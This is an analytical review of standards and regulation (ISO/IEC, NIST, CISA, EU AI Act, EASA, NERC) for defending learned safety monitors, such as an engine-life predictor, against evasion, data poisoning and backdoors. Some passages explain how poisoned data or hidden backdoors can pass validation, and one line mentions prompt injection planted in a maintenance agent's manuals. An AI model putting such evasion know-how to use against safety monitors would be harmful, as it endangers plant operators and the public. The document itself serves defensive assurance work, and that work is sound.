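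To limit poisoning, the report recommends controlling who can change the training data and recording where the data came from. It warns that an attacker can design poisoned data so that the trained network passes local tests because the harmful behaviour is in neurons that normal data don't activate. Developers can remove these neurons and briefly retrain the network on data they have kept secure.

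### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning this advice into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. Specialists in AI and functional safety are writing it together. Part 1 contains the requirements, which developers will use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards institute DIN. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance.

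Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* gives examples of application. According to BSI, it will also discuss in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, TR 5469 is still the fuller source on these attacks, but a supplier can't certify a product against it because it contains no requirements.

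### Measuring robustness and naming attacks

ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to measure the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, the mathematical proofs that EASA and Collins Aerospace tried on their bearing predictor. An engineer could follow it to prove that a monitor is stable, but would still have to decide how large an input change to consider and how much error the plant can tolerate.

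NIST's report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is advisory and provides a common vocabulary for attacks. It classifies them partly by the attacker's goal. Suppressing a single warning would be an integrity violation, because the monitor gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. Flooding operators with false alarms until they switch the monitor off would be closer to an availability breakdown.

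The report covers supervised, unsupervised and federated learning, so its terms fit most of the monitors described so far. NIST published the current edition in March 2025 and plans to update it every year (NIST, 2025). An operator could use it to write a threat model, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any product.

### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies is the most directly relevant advice for plant operators. It is voluntary and has four principles:

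1. Understand AI, including its risks and how to develop it securely.
2. Consider whether AI is the right solution for the plant, and protect the data it uses.
3. Establish governance and test the system thoroughly.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies recommend that operators test in stages, starting with simple tests on separate equipment and then moving to more realistic ones that include real hardware. Operators should try the system in the working plant only after enough testing elsewhere. For a predictive maintenance system, the agencies also recommend regular red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses.

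For oversight, the agencies advise operators to record the system's inputs and outputs and to know the ratio of false alarms to real problems. They also advise that staff learn to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

The agencies want plants to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI performs too poorly. They also recommend that operators send data out of the control network to the AI, instead of giving the AI continuous access to that network. An intruder who compromised the AI would then have no direct route back to the controllers. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

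The guidance covers manipulated data only briefly. Its table of risks includes manipulation of an AI system's data and models, but the only AI-specific attack it names is prompt injection, such as planting instructions in a maintenance agent's manuals. Prompt injection wouldn't work on a network that reads only temperatures and pressures.

Elsewhere, the agencies tell operators to protect their data from accidental and deliberate poisoning. They also advise operators to add poisoning and adversarial inputs to their threat models and watch for manipulation attempts. They don't explain how to test a monitor against either attack.

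They don't discuss altered sensor readings as a separate attack either, but some of their advice would help expose it. For example, they recommend a statistical check for unusual predictions of equipment downtime. A similar check would probably have flagged the sudden jump in the predicted life of engine 17.

The agencies advise operators to keep updating their models with new plant data to reduce errors, but this could increase the risk of poisoning. They also want operators to validate models in simulation before deployment, which would catch some corrupted updates but probably not a well-hidden backdoor.

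The agencies add that current international AI standards mostly address office IT rather than industrial systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. They still point operators to several documents from the European standards body ETSI, including one on data supply chain security.

### When does the EU AI Act apply to a monitor?

The AI Act is law throughout the EU, and its strictest duties for products and services apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They also include AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws. EASA is developing separate arrangements for aviation.

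Recital 55 describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. Under the recital, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but create no duties themselves, so the classification of some monitors remains uncertain. On the wording adopted in 2024, Annex III would probably apply as follows:

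| Learned monitor | High-risk under Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Water-pressure monitor that warns of dangerous conditions | Yes | The recital uses this kind of system as an example |
| Detector that looks only for intruders on a grid operator's network | No | Its sole purpose is cybersecurity |
| Detector that looks for both faults and attacks in a water plant | Probably | Cybersecurity is not its only purpose |
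| Predictor that helps a power station save money on pump overhauls | Probably not | It doesn't directly protect people or equipment from danger |
| Estimator that operators need to run the grid | Unclear | The grid may be unable to function without it |
| Anomaly detector in a chemical plant | No | Annex III doesn't list chemical production |

The exclusion for cybersecurity means that the AI Act may not require an intrusion detector to resist evasion, even though intruders have more reason to evade it than any other monitor. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive still requires many energy and water operators to manage cyber risks, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, including intrusion detectors, from December 2027. Unlike the AI Act, neither law lists attacks on trained models.

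Whether a system is high-risk depends heavily on the purpose its supplier states. Suppose two companies sell the same model for spotting unusual tank levels, one only to detect hackers and the other also to prevent overflows. Only the second product may be high-risk. A water company that bought the first product and relied on it to prevent overflows would be using it for a purpose its supplier had not assessed. In some cases, a company that changes a system's purpose takes over the supplier's duties.

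### What must a high-risk monitor withstand?

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their life. For robustness, suppliers must make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by adding backups. For cybersecurity, systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change how they work or what they output.

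Article 15(5) requires suppliers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, the corruption of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The supplier of a high-risk pressure monitor therefore has to consider both false readings and false training data. Because the measures are required only "where appropriate", a supplier can argue that a particular attack is not a realistic risk. The Act also sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

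A European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, prEN 18282, will supply more of the detail. The May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has separate sections on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and evasion.

The draft also has sections on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing and acceptance criteria. The adversarial testing section covers choosing the relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker knows. This structure is more specific than EASA's guidance on adversarial tests.

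The draft standard prEN 18282, from CEN and CENELEC, states that no measure can remove every risk and that some techniques may not be available for every kind of AI. When a technique isn't available, the supplier may use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards, so a supplier can't show that the whole monitor is secure by following prEN 18282 alone.

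Using the standard will be voluntary. However, if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, suppliers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This gives suppliers a strong incentive to follow it, because they would otherwise have to show compliance another way.

### When do the duties begin?

Suppliers still have more than a year to prepare. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as water and electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed linking the start of these duties to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported, but the final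 law set fixed dates.

The standard, prEN 18282, may be published in time. Its planned publication date is 12 January 2027, which would leave suppliers of Annex III systems nearly 11 months before they must comply. National standards bodies began reviewing the draft in May 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gave the German public until 15 July to comment.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI Act standards can skip the final formal vote if the review is positive. Comments from the review would then go into the next edition, so a problem that an expert pointed out in 2026 could remain in the first.

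Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk systems in service before the start date have to comply only if their design changes significantly after it. Plants often keep equipment for decades, so many existing monitors could stay outside the rules for a long time. Routine retraining could bring them under the rules if it counts as a significant change.

### Nuclear plants and power grids

Nuclear regulators impose strict security rules but have mostly just given advice on AI. In the United States, the federal regulation 10 CFR 73.54 requires nuclear plants to defend against cyberattacks on digital systems involved in safety, security and emergency response. It could apply to a learned monitor that supports one of those functions, but it doesn't mention evasion or poisoning.

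In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its British and Canadian counterparts jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which recommends taking into account how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises plants to match their computer security to the consequences of an attack, but its guidance binds a plant only if the plant's national regulator adopts it.

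Grid rules come closer to the attacks on monitoring. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, can enforce them in the United States once the federal energy regulator has approved them. Three of its standards are particularly relevant:

| NERC standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| TOP-010 | Grid operators must have a process for assessing the quality of their real-time data and analysis |
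| CIP-012 | Operators must protect real-time monitoring data that they send between control centres |
| CIP-015 | Operators must look for unusual activity inside the networks of their more important systems |

Falsified meter readings could pass a quality check under TOP-010 if they agree with one another, as they do in the attacks on state estimation. CIP-012 makes tampering harder on the links between control centres, but it doesn't cover readings sent from a substation to a control centre. Protecting those readings depends on other rules or the operator.

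CIP-015 will probably make anomaly detectors more common on grid networks. The federal regulator approved it in June 2025, and the first compliance deadlines fall in 2028. Operators may use either learned detectors or fixed rules. They must protect the data they collect from unauthorised changes, which would make it harder to poison a detector by editing that data. An intruder could still try to influence what the detector learns by gradually changing the network's behaviour, and CIP-015 doesn't require operators to test for that.

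## Where do the standards fall short of the evidence?

The standards fall short mainly on testing. They tell suppliers and operators to consider manipulated data, but they rarely specify how strong an attack to test or explain how the result should change the safety argument. Some other criticisms, such as the complaint that the standards don't address retraining, are weaker than they sound.

An assurance case is a good way to find the gaps because every claim in it needs evidence.

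### An assurance case for an engine-life predictor

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for building a safety case for a trained model. AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a standard argument with their own evidence. This takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the process produced 34 pieces of evidence.

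Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for classifiers trained offline, but their stages also fit a life predictor, which outputs a number instead of a class.

Suppose an airline inspects its engines at fixed intervals and wants to schedule inspections using a predictor instead. Mechanics must find wear while an engine still has at least 25 cycles left. The airline plans to inspect an engine when its predicted remaining life falls to 60 cycles.

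The airline first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. AMLAS allows a comparison with an existing system, and EASA's *Concept Paper* says AI should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. The top claim could therefore be that engines on the predictor's schedule are no more likely to wear out unnoticed than engines on the fixed schedule.

AMLAS covers only the model, so the developers have to turn this claim into something they can measure. If the predictor overestimates an engine's life by 35 cycles, its prediction reaches 60 when the engine has 25 left, which is just in time. They therefore require that the prediction never exceed the true life by more than 35 cycles once an engine has 60 or fewer left. Underestimates only bring the inspection forward, so the limit on them can be looser.

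Four claims would support the requirement:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Data: the records represent the engines in service | A log of how engineers collected and processed the records, and the results of their checks |
| Model: overestimates stay within 35 cycles | Tests on data the developers have never seen, mathematical proofs, or both |
| Deployment: this still holds when the predictor runs on the airline's own data | Realistic trials, then monitoring in service |
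| Attack: nobody can push an overestimate past 35 cycles unnoticed | The airline has to design this part itself |

Hawkins and colleagues ask that the records supporting the data claim be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Their checks would reveal a batch of wrong labels or records from a fleet that flew only in cold climates. But a patient attacker can supply false readings that appear to meet these criteria. Comparing several sensors, which the paper suggests for finding drift, would help if the attacker controls only one of them. The evidence is still incomplete if the airline can't show who was able to alter the records.

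A more basic problem with the model claim is that there are too few engines to test it well, even if nobody interferes. A separate team should gather the verification data, hide it from the developers and look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Suppose this team tests 100 engines and finds no overestimate above 35 cycles. The airline can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of similar engines would exceed that limit. To bring that down to one in 1,000, it would need to test about 3,000 engines with no failures. That much data is hard to collect because airlines try not to run engines until they wear out.

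Deployment provides the best evidence in the case. AMLAS describes a shadow deployment, in which a new model runs in the real environment while the established system stays in use. The airline could run the predictor for two years while keeping its inspections, and each inspection would show whether the prediction was right. However, an attacker has good reason to wait until the airline stops those inspections, so a successful trial is weak evidence that the predictor would withstand deliberate interference.

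Hawkins and colleagues mention adversarial behaviour only at this stage, as one possible source of erroneous inputs alongside noise and a complex environment. Developers have to predict such errors, log them and show that the system detects them and responds safely. In one of their examples, a car briefly stops detecting a pedestrian, and it can ignore the gap in detection because people don't vanish. ConfGuard, the defence for maintenance agents, applies similar reasoning when an engine's remaining life appears to rise.

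AMLAS has no separate argument for attacks. It treats security as a safety requirement when it affects the safety of the model's output, as a false reading that postpones an inspection clearly does. The airline could attack its own predictor, prove limits on the effect of small input changes, and add a monitor like ConfGuard. But on simulated engines, a patient attacker who knew ConfGuard's limits could still suppress some warnings, and the airline would have no results for real engines.

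The airline could honestly make the top claim only under the assumption that nobody can falsify the readings on their way to the predictor. AMLAS allows such assumptions, but developers must state them, monitor them in service and reduce the risk if one fails. The airline could authenticate each message from the engine and return to fixed inspections whenever authentication fails. Most of the confidence in the attack claim would then come from protecting the data rather than from testing the model.

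### Which gaps are real?

Five gaps hold up against the documents:

| Experimental finding | What the rule or method asks | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An optimised attack raised one network's error from about 8 cycles to 45 | EASA links failure rates to average performance and treats adversarial cases separately | The largest overestimate an attacker could cause, included in the failure analysis |
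| Changes of 0.05% or less in three sensors misled life predictors, while replay replaced all of a detector's readings | EASA asks for tests of small changes but sets no size | Which readings each attacker could reach, how far they could move them and for how long |
| A filter and adversarial training each worked well against a fixed pattern but failed about half the time against an adapted one | EASA suggests searching for harmful inputs and retraining on them | A new attack on the retrained model and all its filters together |
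| Attacks computed on one network misled others, and an attacker could keep three networks in agreement | EASA wants redundant items to have uncorrelated errors | Error correlations under a coordinated attack |
| Contaminating 1% of the training data cut one detector's F1 score from 0.85 to 0.34 | AMLAS asks for good-quality data, and EASA lists poisoning as a risk | Who could alter each record, and how much one source could change the model |

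The first shortfall is in how EASA connects testing to safety. Applicants can estimate a model's error in service by adding a generalisation gap, the expected loss of performance on new data, to its error in training. If the predictor breaks the 35-cycle limit in 0.5% of training windows and the gap is at most 0.3 percentage points, it should break the limit in at most 0.8% of windows in service. EASA notes that these errors are averages and tells applicants to take that into account. However, the 0.8% figure does not bound how often the predictor breaks the limit on windows chosen by an attacker.

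EASA looks beyond average error in some respects. It asks applicants to find the operating conditions in which errors are unusually high, and to test every pair of the parameters that define those conditions, but an attack can involve many more than two parameters. If a predictor reads 14 sensors and engineers divide each one's range into low, normal and high, there are 819 combinations of two sensors' readings to test and nearly 4.8 million combinations of all 14. Most of these never occur, so testing them all would be wasteful, but an optimised attack searches for the few that do harm.

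EASA also tells applicants to update the safety assessment with a model's measured performance on test data, but its objective on adversarial cases contains no such instruction. An applicant could therefore find a harmful input, add it to the training data and leave the estimated failure rate unchanged.

The second gap matters because a limit on input changes means little until someone connects it to the physical world. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an image classifier proven to tolerate pixel changes below 0.06, and a user can learn little from that proof about how the classifier performs in rain. Engine data have the same problem, since someone who tampers with one thermometer can change one reading by many degrees, while a device on the aircraft's data bus might change every reading that passes through it. A test that moves all 21 sensors by at most 1% represents neither attack.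 EASA's security risk assessment should identify both routes, but EASA doesn't tell testers to use them when choosing the size of the changes.

The draft European standard prEN 18282 may do better. According to iTeh Standards' summary, *prEN 18282*, the draft will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure meets its goal. However, aviation has separate arrangements.

EASA's rule on redundancy leaves a gap that is easy to underestimate, because two predictors whose errors are uncorrelated in ordinary service can still share a weakness. If each predictor misses 1% of worn engines and their errors are independent, both miss the same engine one time in 10,000, and tests on ordinary data might well support that figure. But if one false pattern fools both predictors, the chance that both miss depends on whether somebody carries out the attack.

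No document sets a universal false-alarm budget, but this is a weaker criticism because three alarms a day may be manageable at one plant and too many at another. Hawkins and colleagues give true and false positive rates as examples of what developers should specify, and EASA asks for target values and thresholds that the operator can monitor in service. Testers could measure detection under attack at those thresholds, which would make results from different suppliers easier to compare.

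The standards also mostly cover retraining. AMLAS has developers repeat the deployment stage for every update, EASA puts the training data and the model under change control, and the industrial report TR 5469 restricts learning in service. But a reviewer can follow every step and still approve an update that contains carefully poisoned data.

The aviation rules also don't automatically treat a monitor as harmless just because it only gives advice. A predictor that replaces an inspection needs evidence proportionate to the harm it could cause, and EASA doesn't let applicants lower the assurance level of items inside the learned component. The harder case is a predictor that mechanics gradually come to trust in place of an inspection, although nobody has approved it as a replacement. EASA considers reliance acceptable if the user can still oversee the system and excessive if not, and it asks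 for tests of this. But it hasn't yet issued guidance on the initial safety assessment of maintenance systems, where this problem is most likely to arise.

### Who wants safety and security assessed together?

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from official bodies, as in TR 5469 and the guidance from CISA and its partner agencies. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reviews existing and planned standards to identify gaps. It covers the broader trustworthiness of AI as well as traditional security, so it considers more than stolen or altered data when it discusses attacks.

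Regulators also support a joint assessment, at least in principle. In slides on information security, EASA lists deliberate interference alongside equipment failures and human factors as causes of harm, and rates the effects of all three on one scale from minor to catastrophic. The slides offer this scale as the answer to "When is enough, enough?" A security team can use the scale to give more protection to a reading that could bring down an aircraft than to one that could only delay a flight.

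The scale works less well for likelihood, because sabotage does not occur at a stable rate. People making a joint assessment therefore need to judge who could reach the sensor and how much effort that would take.

In a paper for a 2026 regional meeting of aviation authorities, EASA says that its themes for trustworthy AI are most useful when authorities consider them together, "rather than as separate checklists". It mentions robustness testing and a clear link to the safety assessment. The concept paper only partly follows this good advice, because it doesn't specify how adversarial results should affect that assessment.

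EASA could still correct this in the third issue of the concept paper, which it released as a proposal and opened for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The announcement describes a wider scope that includes reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems, but it doesn't mention any change to adversarial testing.

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a guide by a European Defence Agency working group, lists evasion and poisoning attacks alongside data drift, hardware failures and people's loss of skill. A team using the guide would at least see that a hidden fault and a hidden attack could produce the same wrong output. The group's research concerns image recognition, so its choice of attacks may not suit vibration sensors or flow meters.

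A security assurance case applies the structure of a safety case to claims about security. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) aims to help companies, particularly in the car industry, show that their products are acceptably secure. It studies how companies should manage security documents to use them as evidence, and whether machine learning can help build the arguments by identifying security requirements.

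For the engine predictor, a security case could supply evidence that nobody can falsify messages from the engine. The safety case would cite that evidence wherever it depends on the readings being authentic. If somebody later found a flaw in the authentication, the airline would know at once which safety claims the flaw had weakened and could bring back the inspections. If the two cases were kept in separate files, the security team might fix the flaw without telling the people who had relied on the authentication.

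Another proposal would define "attack potential" ratings for deep learning. Security evaluators use these ratings to describe how much effort an attack takes, including the time, skill and equipment. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* describes the proposed standard, which is primarily for image recognition, though other fields may use it. A version for engine monitors would need different entries, such as physical access to the aircraft and possession of data from similar engines. That version would give EASA's adversarial tests a scale they currently lack, so two applicants could report results against attackers of the same strength.

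### The case against adding adversarial requirements

Ordinary security may protect sensor data better than any change to a model. Every attack on an engine predictor described so far requires someone to write false data. If the aircraft authenticates its readings and the airline controls access to the archive, an attacker outside those protections can't deliver the false data, however fragile the predictor is. These protections also cover later models and anyone else who uses the readings, whereas adversarial training protects only one model.

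The legal security duties in Part-IS already point in this direction, and Jones Day lists predictive maintenance among the activities that have widened the industry's attack surface. A regulator with limited staff could reasonably enforce these duties before adding tests that few inspectors know how to judge. No confirmed attack on a learned industrial or aerospace monitor is evidence against that choice.

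This is the strongest argument against new requirements, but its strength depends on where the false data enter the system. Authentication doesn't help against a tampered sensor or a backdoor that a supplier has planted. The airline also still needs to know whether a failed protection would lead to a slightly early inspection or a missed one.

Human review and physical trips still provide protection if the monitor fails. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a backup without machine learning may reduce how much developers have to prove about the model. For example, a bearing monitor backed by a hard-wired temperature trip should need less evidence than one that works alone. In many plants the monitor adds to existing checks, so an attacker who defeats it leaves the plant as protected as it was before the monitor was installed, provided the operators haven't relaxed those checks.

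The engine predictor is different because it removes the inspection that would have caught its mistakes. Having a person approve each prediction doesn't fully replace that inspection, since the reviewer may see only the same false data. Hawkins and colleagues also warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The airline could instead keep a maximum interval between inspections. If it used to inspect every 100 cycles and let the predictor extend this to no more than 200, false readings alone could never delay an inspection beyond 200 cycles. The airline would give up some of the savings, but no one would need to predict the next attack.

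Detailed tests also become outdated quickly. In the engine experiments of 2020, an attack of 100 small steps did much more damage than a one-step attack. A rule that specified the one-step attack might have approved networks that failed against the 100-step attack. Suppliers could also train their models to pass the specified test, which would improve the test result without making the monitor much safer.

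A rule can avoid this by stating what the attacker knows and can access, and leaving the choice of attack to the tester. But the result then depends on the tester's skill, and a weak team may report that a model is secure because the team failed to break it. The tester would therefore have to be independent and describe its search for attacks in enough detail for others to judge it. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a fixed test, but it would stay useful for longer.

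EDA notes that no single defence covers every vulnerability and that defences can reduce a model's performance. Extra tests at every update could also discourage operators from updating a model, and an outdated model might miss ordinary faults, which are far more common than attacks on monitors.

The most serious drawback of adversarial testing is delay. Suppose ten bearings in a fleet fail dangerously each year without warning, and a new monitor would catch eight of them. If testing delayed the monitor by a year, those eight would go undetected. Suppose also that, without testing, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that suppresses all eight warnings. The expected loss is 0.08 warnings a year, so even if testing prevented every such attack, it would take 100 years to make up for the delay. The 1% is a guess because there are no known attacks from which to estimate it, but it would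 have to be much higher to justify the wait.

Delaying a monitor's approval does less harm when the monitor would replace an existing check. If inspections already catch eight of the ten failures and the monitor would catch the same eight for less money, a delay postpones the savings without reducing safety. Once the monitor replaces the inspections, an attack could suppress warnings that they would have provided. Regulators could therefore require little adversarial testing for monitors that only add a warning, and much more when an operator wants to give up an inspection.
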